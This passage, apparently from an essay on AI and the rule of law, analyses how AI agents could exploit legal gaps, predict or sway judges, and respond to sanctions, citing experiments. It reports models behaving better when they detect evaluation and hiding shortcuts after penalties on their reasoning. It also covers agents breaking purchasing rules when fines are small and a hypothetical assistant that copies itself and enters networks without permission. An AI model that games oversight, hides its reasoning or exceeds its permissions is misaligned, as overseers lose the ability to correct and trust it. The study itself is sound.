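Models did badly on an early test of finding flaws in laws. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies hidden legal flaws that disrupt government as soon as somebody notices them. In 2017, for example, Australians realised that several members of parliament held a second citizenship, which the constitution had prohibited since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the crisis lasted about 18 months. For the test, lawyers planted serious flaws in existing statutes, and models reviewed the texts as if working for Australia's legislative drafting office. The best of six models,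 an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error larger than the result.

The results differ from SocioHack's partly because the tasks differ. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer per statute, and finding it could require following a definition through many provisions. SocioHack used short summaries of rules, allowed 60 plans and gave the model feedback on how well each round had gone. A real bill is closer to the Australian test in length and complexity, but someone looking for a loophole can try as often as they like and needs only one that works.

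That last point makes an incomplete search risky for the defence. Suppose a bill has ten gaps and a search has an independent 61 percent chance of finding each one. It will find all ten less than 1 percent of the time. Even with a 95 percent chance for each gap, it would miss at least one in about 40 percent of such bills. Smith's comparison with plugging nine holes out of ten applies here. But a gap that a thorough search misses will usually be harder for others to find too, unless they have a better model.

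According to the LessWrong post, lawmakers could secure that advantage for themselves. A government could keep the strongest models to itself for a time and spend months testing a bill in private. It could also require a licence for risky activities, which leaves less room for creative compliance than a list of prohibitions. By default, though, companies adopt new AI faster than governments do, and they can study a published law while keeping their plans secret. If a legislature drafts a bill with the best model of 2027 and the law takes effect three months later, newer models may already be finding gaps in it.

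The post therefore recommends broad standards alongside better drafting, but it warns that standards work best when unusual cases are rare. If AI makes it easy to find legal workarounds, thousands of people could each present a different plausible one. A court would have to consider each on its merits, and the conduct could continue until it ruled.

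## What happens when the AI can predict or sway the judge

Broad standards deter schemers partly because nobody can be sure how a court will apply them. That uncertainty would not deter an AI that could foresee the ruling. Holmes's *The Path of the Law* defines law as predictions of what courts will do, and nothing more. Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the consequences the law will impose on him, pays a lawyer for those predictions. A superhuman optimizer might make better predictions itself.

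A ruling can be both predictable and mistaken, and an AI could benefit from knowing about the mistake in advance. Taken literally, Holmes's definition of law as whatever courts will do leaves no room for such a mistake, because any act that a court is certain to excuse is lawful. But a judge who is still deciding a case can't find the answer by predicting her own decision. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions.

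### What doubt about the line does

The economic analysis of vague standards owes much to Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and an article they published the following year. They found that a defendant who may escape liability under a vague standard has less reason to take care. But each extra bit of care also makes liability less likely, which can give the defendant a reason to take more care than the law requires.

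Suppose a factory runs noisy machines for *x* hours a night. It earns 160*x* − 10*x*² dollars, and the noise does 10*x*² dollars of harm to the neighbours. Earnings minus harm are highest at four hours. If a judge finds that the factory ran longer than was reasonable, it must pay for all the harm. The table shows what a factory that cares only about money would do if every point in the range is equally likely.

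| Where the judge might draw the line | Hours the factory runs |
|---|---|
| At exactly four hours | 4.0 |
| Anywhere from three to five | 3.6 |
| Anywhere from zero to eight | 4.4 |

The line averages four hours in every row, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. When the range is narrow, stopping a little earlier greatly reduces the risk of having to pay, and the factory becomes too careful. Stopping earlier by the same amount reduces that risk only slightly when the range is wide, so the factory becomes careless.

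The factory is extra cautious only because its liability jumps when it crosses the line. If it had to pay only for the harm beyond the permitted amount, a slight excess would cost it almost nothing, and doubt could only make it less careful. The jump also complicates the usual advice to multiply damages when wrongdoers often escape liability. In the narrow case, a factory that runs for four hours has an even chance of being held liable, so the usual advice would double the damages and make the factory even more cautious. To get it to run for four hours, a court would have to cut damages to two-thirds of the harm.

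If the factory has an AI that knows where the judge will draw the line, it runs right up to that line and never pays. In the narrow case, its average profit rises from about $408 to $477 a night, while the neighbours' uncompensated harm rises from about $91 to $163. The neighbours lose roughly what the factory gains, because the factory no longer holds back out of doubt about where the line is.

Whether that is unjust depends on where the judge has drawn the line. If it is in the right place, an actor that stops exactly there is doing what the law requires. Companies already value this kind of certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. But the neighbours can also read a rule that an agency has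 clarified, whereas an AI's owner can keep a forecast private.

According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, less uncertainty tends to bring more compliant behaviour, but the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. An AI that can predict rulings would both reduce uncertainty and act as a very good legal adviser, so we can't tell from the theory whether it would increase or decrease compliance.

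### Choosing the acts a judge will wrongly excuse

Prediction does more damage when the AI uses it to find a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge estimates how far an act exceeds a limit, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed. An act two standard deviations over the limit escapes only if the judge errs by more than that much in the offender's favour, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time.

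If the act is worth $10,000 and the sanction is $50,000, an ordinary offender faces an expected sanction of about $48,900 and would lose about $38,900 on average, so the deterrence condition holds easily. An AI that could choose among 1,000 such acts and foresee the judge's errors would find about 23 that the judge will excuse. It would carry out only those and gain about $230,000. Raising the sanction to $5 million would change nothing, because the AI would never be sanctioned for those 23 acts.

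More blatant acts would require a longer search. About one act in 740 escapes at three standard deviations over the line, but an AI that could consider a million such acts would still have about 1,350 to choose from.

Real forecasts would be imperfect. If the AI could foresee a quarter of the variance in the judge's errors, the most promising of its 1,000 acts would have about a one-in-three chance of escaping, rising to about two in three if it could foresee half. With these stakes, a crossing benefits the AI only when the chance of escape is above 80 percent, so the sanction would still deter it in both cases. The sanction would stop working once the AI could foresee about three-fifths of the variance. Until then, courts could also raise the sanction.

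### How well anyone can forecast a ruling

*DRAssist* (2025) cites two older forecasting systems that did fairly well. One used correlations among US Supreme Court justices' votes to predict individual justices' decisions, and was right 83 percent of the time. The other was right 75 percent of the time about the European Court of Human Rights, but it worked from the text of judgments, which the court writes once it knows the result, so it may have used clues that nobody would have before the decision.

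Language models quickly improved at one narrow task, predicting the outcomes of cases about breaches of loyalty and care. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Judge AI* that successive OpenAI models did this with 27, 73 and then 78 percent accuracy. The last of these models, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) has since assembled 30 recent European human rights cases to test newer reasoning models, with law students assessing the reasoning behind each forecast.

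Average accuracy, such as 78 percent, is a poor measure of how well an optimizer could exploit a judge. It can understate the risk, because an optimizer only needs to recognise a few cases it can forecast confidently. It can also overstate the risk, because a forecaster can score well by learning which side usually wins, without learning anything about when judges go wrong.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested something closer to that second ability. They used an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The experimenters had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The defendant's sympathetic qualities should have made no legal difference. But when precedent supported the conviction, all the judges who saw the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, compared with about 40 percent of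 those who saw the sympathetic one.

When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, GPT-4o predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in each version. When precedent favored the other side, it predicted 18 in one version and 17 in the other. It missed the influence of sympathy, which an exploiter would want to know about. The judges' written explanations never mentioned sympathy, so a model that learns from opinions may be unable to detect its influence. A stronger AI might detect it by comparing thousands of rulings with the facts of each case. The groups of judges were tiny, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

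### When the judge is also an AI

The case in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) was about a car crash. A passenger was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska doesn't cap them. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the crash happened, while a South Dakota court must apply a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

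The 61 federal judges in the original study reached the designated legal answer 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran caution that judges who departed from the designated answer when applying the standard may have been using the discretion it gave them.

An AI judge is open to exploitation by anyone who can run a copy of it. If the judge wrongly excuses one act in 1,000, a person who tries a single act has little chance of being excused. An AI with access to the same model could test 100,000 acts in private and find about 100 that the judge would excuse. Near-random human rulings are much worse law, but they're harder to exploit in this way because nobody can predict them.

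Other experiments found AI judges far less steady. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that models were unreliable when the wording changed. *Silicon Formalism* also describes a test in which some models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions when asked them again in identical words. Both tests used harder questions than the car crash case, which had a fairly clear answer. An optimizer would seek out hard questions, and if only 1 percent of 2,000 wordings produced a favourable answer, it would have 20 to choose from.

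An AI could also sway the judge through argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judges, counting different settings of the same model separately, decided between them. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of advocacy. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time on average, and between 63 and over 90 percent in the most lopsided pairings.

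Judges should be open to some persuasion, since a judge whom no argument can move isn't giving the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a judge may look resistant to persuasion only because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Still, a side's chance of winning a given case shouldn't depend so heavily on who writes its brief. The larger commercial models were among the least persuadable judges, but none of the advocates they faced was far more capable than they were.

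Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. But Kolt notes that several American federal judges have already used AI to research and draft opinions. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) object that private interests shape these models, which makes them unreliable arbiters of what words mean. An AI that could influence a model's training could therefore sway a judge who uses that model, even if the AI never appears in court.

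Kolt adds that most legal agents will probably run on a few base models, so one flaw could affect many of them. If the AI that plans a crossing and the AI that judges it share a base model, the planner's own assessment of the act would be a good predictor of the ruling.

### Choosing the court, the case and the precedent

The car crash also shows how a party can gain from the choice of court even when no judge makes a mistake. If two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, a Wyoming court awards the passenger $250,000 and a South Dakota court awards $750,000, though each applies its own law correctly. An AI that drafted contracts could include a clause that sends disputes to the court it prefers.

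The legal scholar Marc Galanter described a subtler advantage in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). He contrasted one-shotters, such as a person injured in a single accident, with repeat players, such as the insurance company on the other side. Both care about the result of the case, but the repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its next thousand cases. It can settle when it expects a loss that would set a bad precedent, and fight when it expects a ruling that will help it later.

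Suppose 100 people sue over an AI's business practice, and the AI can tell that ten of them would win. It settles with those ten for $100,000 each, $1 million in total, because a single loss might force it to abandon a practice worth $50 million. It defeats the other 90 in court. The published cases include only those 90 victories, so later judges and claimants will conclude that the practice is lawful. None of the ten had a reason to turn down a good settlement for a precedent that would mostly benefit strangers.

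Human firms already do this, but they can't always tell which cases they will lose. Better forecasts would make the strategy easier to carry out and more thorough. It would also be hard to notice, because the vast majority of cases end without a published opinion, as Posner and Saran point out.

An AI could instead overload the court. A judge with 2,000 working hours and 400 cases has five hours for each, but only half an hour if AI-written claims raise the number to 4,000. Judges are less accurate when they rush. If rushing doubled the standard deviation of the judge's errors in the earlier example, each of the 1,000 acts would be only one standard deviation over the line, and the number of safe acts would rise from 23 to about 159. Filing fees could discourage this, but they would also keep out people with little money.

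The quality of briefs need not fall as their number grows. In an experiment published on Lawfare, an AI answered questions from the oral argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Its first answer on a central precedent included points that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But the AI also showed weaknesses when a question contained a made-up holding. Judges might use such tools to prepare harder questions, so advocates wouldn't be the only ones to benefit.

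### Behaving well when it counts

An AI that can predict which of its acts a judge will examine can behave well in those cases and misbehave in others, without needing to foresee the ruling. The closest evidence comes from safety tests. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

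In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated than when they didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

None of these experiments involved a court. But a court checking whether an AI had acted in good faith might ask for a demonstration under the same conditions, and a model that recognised the demonstration could pass it even if it had acted in bad faith. Records of what the AI did before anyone complained would be better evidence, provided the AI couldn't edit them.

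### Should courts be harder to predict?

Making rulings less predictable might defeat forecasting, but predictable courts are a central aim of the rule of law. Kolt draws on the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, who held that laws should be public, stable, intelligible and possible to obey. People can't confidently sign leases or build garages if they have no idea what a judge will do. An AI that told everyone what the law required would serve that aim, and an AI needs good-faith predictions of rulings to follow the law itself.

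This is a good reply to complaints about actors who stop exactly at the line. It doesn't justify the 23 acts, because the rule of law requires judges to apply known rules, and those acts escape only when judges fail to do so. If the judge's errors were half as large, each of the 1,000 acts would be four standard deviations over the line, and the expected number that escape would fall from 23 to about 0.03. Honest people would also find the rulings easier to predict.

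When judges can't become that accurate, adding more of them may help. Suppose three judges decide by majority and each independently excuses 2.3 percent of the acts. The majority would then excuse only about 0.15 percent, or one or two acts in 1,000. If half the variance in the judges' errors came from something they shared, such as their training, the majority would excuse about nine in 1,000. Three copies of one AI judge would share nearly all their errors and excuse about 23.

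A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time. If judges were independently right 52 percent of the time, as in the car crash experiment, a panel of three would be right 53 percent of the time.

Under random review, officials would draw lots after a court excused an act to decide whether a new judge should rehear the case. If the AI can't foresee the new judge's errors, it again faces a risk on every act. With a gain of $10,000 and a sanction of $50,000, reviewing about 21 percent of excused acts would be enough to deter it. With a sanction of $500,000, just over 2 percent would be enough. But innocent people would sometimes have to defend themselves twice, and the second judge would wrongly condemn a few of them. An AI that could predict every available judge would still escape sanctions by choosing acts that all of them would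 excuse.

Courts could also correct their mistakes later, once somebody had noticed a pattern. In criminal cases, American law largely rules this out, because the Constitution forbids retrying a person for the same offence after an acquittal. Civil courts have more freedom to correct mistakes, but people need to be able to rely on a judgment once the time for appeal has passed. Taking back the gain also wouldn't deter the AI by itself. If the AI had to return $10,000 whenever a later court caught the error, and kept it otherwise, it would lose nothing by trying.

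Adding a penalty would fix that, but it would also punish people who had relied on a court's ruling. A court could limit the penalty to actors that had predicted the error and meant to exploit it, much as equity treats a builder who knew he was building over the boundary. The court would then need to see the AI's forecasts, which the AI would have a strong incentive not to keep.

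## Whether sanctions deter AI agents

A penalty for exploiting a judge's error deters an AI only if the AI would lose something that matters to its goals. Courts can take people's money or liberty, but an AI agent has no body to lock up, and the money it handles usually belongs to somebody else.

Punishment could still influence AI agents in several ways. An agent can read a threat and weigh it before acting. Trainers can penalise conduct they dislike, which changes the model whether or not it understood a threat. A court can make the owner pay, which gives the owner a reason to restrict or replace the agent. Evidence that punishment works in one of these ways is weak evidence about the others.

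### What an AI could lose

Kolt lists several sanctions for an agent that breaks the law. Authorities could disable or deregister it, ban it from certain activities, confiscate its assets, modify it or destroy it. How much any of these would matter depends on what the agent is trying to do. A one-month suspension would set back an agent that manages a five-year investment plan, but not one that finishes its task in ten minutes. Confiscation would matter to almost any agent with a long project, because it needs money and computing power to continue. But if the agent holds no assets of its own, the loss falls on its owner.

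Modification would be a loss for an AI that wants its present goal achieved, but the AI would also have a reason to resist it, as in Salib and Goldstein's game.

Deletion may be one of the mildest sanctions, though it sounds like the harshest. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI work toward a single goal, and one copy can raise the group's output by 1 percent through a crossing. Even if the authorities are certain to delete that copy, the group loses only 0.1 percent of its workers until somebody starts a replacement, so the crossing still serves the goal. To deter such an AI, a sanction has to set back the shared goal more than the crossing advances it.

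### Finding the AI that did it

A court also has to identify the right agent to sanction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* with an invented story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The logs record which version of the agent approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it.

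Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an act to the human behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a sanction could affect.

They argue that thin identification is often not enough. If a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Walmart liable. The company can't watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it. Likewise, an owner who checked every decision an AI agent made would lose the benefit of having one.

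If a court couldn't tell the assistant's eighteen copies apart and punished one at random, it would have a 1 in 18 chance of choosing the offender. That would ruin deterrence if each copy cared only about its own task. If all eighteen shared one goal, the court would only have to identify the group, because punishing any copy would set back that goal. So whether the copies count as one offender or eighteen depends on their goals, which a court can't learn from their version number.

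Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), founders would have to disclose who owned the A-corp, and the assets listed under its name could be confiscated.

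The certificate would solve thin identification directly, and competition would produce thick identification. Whatever its goals, an AI needs computing power. The AIs in charge of an A-corp could lose theirs if they shared the certificate with an AI that had other goals, so they would choose their subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with resources to lose. Such an A-corp would take precautions against harming people, even if none of its AIs cared about the law, because paying damages would use up resources it needed.

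This is a plausible account of how a court could find an entity to sanction, but careless A-corps would fail only after doing some damage. Like any company, an A-corp could also have too few assets to pay a judgment. And an AI that stole computing power, or paid a person to act on its behalf, would leave no certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that too few AIs would use A-corps voluntarily, so they would have the law require it, using control over access to American markets and computing power. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has instead argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

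### Putting the legal cost into the decision

Once a court can find the right agent, the prospect of a sanction still has to affect what the agent does. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that it can. In their main example, an AI trader told to maximise profit might discover spoofing, which means placing large orders and intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them, so as to mislead the market. If no human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, no human is guilty of the crime, and neither is the AI, because it lacks the moral capacities that criminal law requires. Such behaviour is plausible, since Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI trading agents developed pump-and-dump schemes that nobody had requested.

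Nerantzi and Sartor would set blame aside and focus on deterrence, under a regime separate from criminal law. Critics of Becker's theory object that human offenders often know little about the odds of punishment and calculate badly, and that punishing people purely to deter crime treats them as instruments. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to an AI that is built to maximise a measurable quantity and has no moral rights. They call such an AI *machina economica*, after the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economics textbooks.

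Their deterrence formula uses sanctions that exceed the offender's gain and rise as the chance of detection falls, which is the deterrence condition rearranged:

*S* > *g* / *p*.

If spoofing would earn $100,000 and the authorities catch one case in twenty, the sanction must be more than $2 million.

A developer could go further and program the AI to subtract the sanction whenever it judges its own plan to be illegal. The chance of getting caught would then no longer matter, and a charge slightly above $100,000 would be enough to deter a plan that was certainly spoofing. However, the charge needed would depend on how the AI classified its plans. If it assigned only a 2 percent chance that a court would condemn some new trick worth $100,000, the charge would have to exceed $5 million. An honest strategy worth $10,000 with a 1 percent chance of looking illegal would then carry an expected charge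 of $50,000, and the AI would abandon it. Nerantzi and Sartor confine sanctions to intentional acts partly to avoid this kind of over-deterrence.

Kolt's three doubts about sanctions all apply to this formula. Owners may refuse to build it in, since the trader's owner gives up $100,000 each time it works. As a partial answer, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project proposes punishing people who fail to build such a mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

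If people couldn't disable a more capable AI, and outside sanctions affected it only through its predictions of them, it would put the chance of punishment near zero, and the threat of sanctions would stop restraining it. A penalty built into the AI's own calculation wouldn't depend on anyone being able to punish it, but it would work only as long as the AI couldn't remove or get around it.

The threat may also fail to motivate the AI. Nerantzi and Sartor avoid this problem by considering AIs with a known utility function, which ranks the AI's possible actions. Language models have no explicit utility function to which developers could add a fine. As Arbel and colleagues explain, these models' goals come from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that no human fully controls. Researchers therefore have to test whether the models respond to legal penalties.

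In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2024) conclude that punishing AIs isn't justified, because it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They do think one can make a coherent case for it by analogy with corporate crime, and that it could deter and express public condemnation. But they prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps wider civil liability. Nerantzi and Sartor also reject criminal guilt for AIs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether sanctions on people would be enough. Nerantzi and Sartor think civil penalties may be smaller than the gain from the crime.

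### When a fine works as a price

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) reported how twelve language models responded to fines. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five printer toner suppliers. A state regulation covered purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

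The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the prompt's information about audits and fines, and ran each combination 25 times. Across the twelve basic combinations, the most obedient model chose a certified supplier 89.5 percent of the time and the least obedient 43.5 percent.

When the prompt said the state "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time. Adding a small, unlikely fine made several of them comply less often. The table shows the largest drop, in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. To calculate the expected fines, the researchers estimated that "unlikely" means 20 percent and "likely" means 80 percent, but the models never saw these estimates.

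| What the prompt said about enforcement | Expected fine | Expected result of breaking the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not stated | Not stated | 100% |
| Audit "unlikely but possible", fine of $2,400 | $480 | $1,920 saved | 34% |
| Audit "likely", fine of $7,200 | $5,760 | $3,360 lost | 100% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of daycare centres. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Lateness had been a breach of what parents owed the staff, but now parents could regard the fine as a low price for extra childcare. Similarly, a model may treat "requires" as settling the matter until a figure prompts it to compare costs.

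Another possible explanation is an ordinary cost calculation. A model that reads only that the law requires something may assume a heavy penalty for disobedience, then obey less when it learns that the penalty is small and unlikely. One test favours the price explanation instead. When the researchers called the same medium-sized amount a "charge" rather than a "fine", Gemini's compliance fell from 64 to 28 percent. But compliance was 60 percent with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and results from only 25 trials are imprecise.

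News of actual enforcement had a large effect. Under a mildly worded rule with a small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time. When the user mentioned that auditors had just fined another office of the same company, compliance rose to 92 percent. The user put that fine at $4,800, twice the amount in the rule, so the news could have changed the model's estimate of both the likelihood and the size of a penalty. News that the other office had escaped an audit reduced compliance, but the reduction was clear in only two models.

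Other pressures could outweigh the threat of a penalty. With the same mild wording and small fine, telling the assistant that the toner was urgent cut compliance to 9 percent or less in every model. Adding an instruction to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the twelve models. But some pressures without any penalty worked better than the law. When no fine was mentioned, compliance averaged 69 percent under the state regulation and 94 percent when the prompt instead described local groups criticising companies that used uncertified suppliers.

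None of these models had anything of its own at stake, since the company would pay any fine. The experiment shows how an agent weighs its owner's legal costs, but not whether the risk of losing its own assets would deter it. It also covered only one kind of purchase and left out the most capable models of the time.

The results for large fines are encouraging for a more capable planner only if it believes the stated odds. It could estimate the odds itself, and it might find ways to reduce them. The assistants in the experiment could only pick a supplier, but a more capable planner might also avoid the rule altogether by splitting a $2,800 order into three orders of about $933, each below the $1,000 threshold.

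### Blocking crimes or punishing them

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions imposed on the agents themselves. They built a simulated town modelled on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a society of Grok agents turned violent and died out within four days. In each of 79 runs, ten agents shared the town for two or three simulated days. All ten used the same Grok model but had different personal profiles. They could work, talk, vote and move around, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson.

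Some runs used prior control, in which software blocked all four crimes before they took effect. Others allowed the crimes and let victims and witnesses report them. An agent whose crime was proven lost some of its "influence", a score that affected its pay. In one version of these runs, the chance of proof matched police statistics from New South Wales, which ranged from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain if the reported crime had happened. Each row of the table gives the total for five runs.

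| What happened to crimes | Length of each run | Crimes | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 days | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Punished, uncertain proof, reports only at the police station | 3 days | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Punished, signed record, reports only at the police station | 3 days | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocked | 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punished, uncertain proof, reports from anywhere | 2 days | 154 | 50 | 21 |
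| Punished, signed record, reports from anywhere | 2 days | 118 | 39 | 36 |

Punishment did not reduce crime when victims had to walk to the police station to report crimes. Once they could report from anywhere, four of five matched pairs of runs had fewer crimes with the signed record than without it. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers signed every action but punished nothing, and those towns remained about as unstable as towns with no records.

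In the two-day punishment runs, one agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

Anchor had instructions in its profile to create conflict, including physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. A sanction can't deter an agent if it gives the agent more of what it was told to seek. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 with the signed record. The record itself may not have caused the drop, because agents also read in their prompts whether proof was certain.

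The sanctions were also too weak to satisfy the deterrence condition. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 for a proven report. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it wasn't. At that reporting rate, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with certain proof, or 500 without it, to outweigh the gain. The experiment is good evidence that weak sanctions didn't stop an agent instructed to cause trouble. It doesn't show whether adequate sanctions would deter an agent that wanted influence.

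Blocking, by contrast, stopped all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs across the studies. The design almost guaranteed this, because the software recognised the four crimes by name and the agents had no way to attack it. Blocking didn't make the agents any less inclined to commit the crimes. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. Agents could also still insult or mislead each other in ordinary messages, which the software didn't check.

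Whether blocking works also depends on who operates it. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the software for everyone. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and erased them from the log. It also upheld all 55 of its own false accusations and so punished innocent agents. When every organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

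These results come from a single model, and the researchers had designed the blocking system they were testing. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they published their hypotheses before each study and reported every run. A more capable planner could try to exploit what the experiment held fixed, by looking for harmful combinations of permitted acts or attacking the blocking software. It might also be easier to deter than Anchor if a sanction could set back its goal, since it would understand the consequences better.

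### Penalties that change the model

Anchor kept the same profile and the same underlying model after every sanction. A penalty in training, by contrast, makes the penalised behaviour less likely in future, even if the model neither remembers the penalty nor cares about it. If a court ordered developers to retrain an AI that had broken the law, the order would work this way and not through fear.

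Trainers still can't choose exactly what the model learns. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn never to urinate indoors, or it may learn only to avoid the living room and think the bedroom is allowed.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have been misled about how often it took shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

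This was one accidental case, and penalising the shortcuts themselves might have worked better. But it shows a serious risk for courts, which could use an agent's written reasoning as evidence that it knew about a rule and disregarded it. In the toner experiment, 96 percent of the recommendations that broke the rule mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. If developers then used the same records to decide what to penalise in training, later models might break the rule just as often but stop writing about it.

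Models can recognise tests, and a more capable AI might also work out which acts lead to retraining. It might then avoid those acts while trainers were watching, and keep the goal that the penalty was meant to change. Trainers would need evidence of the AI's actions, such as payment records, that didn't depend on its own account.

### Sanctions on the owner

Owners can respond to a fine even if their agents can't, and the toner experiment suggests that they have effective ways to do so. Choosing a different model changed compliance by as much as 46 percentage points. When users pressed the assistants to break the rule, an instruction to obey the law regardless raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 points under the two weakest levels of enforcement, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. The company could also have a person review urgent orders, as Okamoto and colleagues recommend.

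Owners, too, can treat a fine that is too small as a price. Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchases like the one in the experiment. Breaking the rule every time saves $2.4 million in total, while a 20 percent chance of a $2,400 fine on each purchase costs $480,000 on average. A company that cared only about money would pick the least obedient model. At the same odds, each fine would have to exceed $12,000 to change that choice.

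Okamoto and colleagues also tested a board policy that told the assistant to minimise costs and not to let a fine stop it when the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. Under that policy, compliance fell to between 0 and 4 percent in five of the models, whatever the size of the fine, even though the large fine would have cost the company more than it saved. Regulators could therefore achieve more by making the company want to comply than by making the threat in the prompt harsher.

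Fining owners works while they can see and change what their agents do. If a more capable AI could hide its conduct or resist a shutdown, its owner might pay the fine and still be unable to stop the next violation.

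## Whether the rule of law needs an enforcer stronger than those it governs

If an AI's owner can't stop it, someone else has to, because injunctions, damages and fines all depend on an enforcer. The police can usually overpower a burglar, but it is less clear who could overpower an AI more capable than any government. Philosophers faced a similar problem long before AI, because kings and states have no enforcer above them either.

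### Why philosophers tied law to equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes started from the fact that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Nobody is safe alone, so everyone has a reason to accept a common power that keeps the peace. Without that power, he thought, agreements were worth little, and he wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words".

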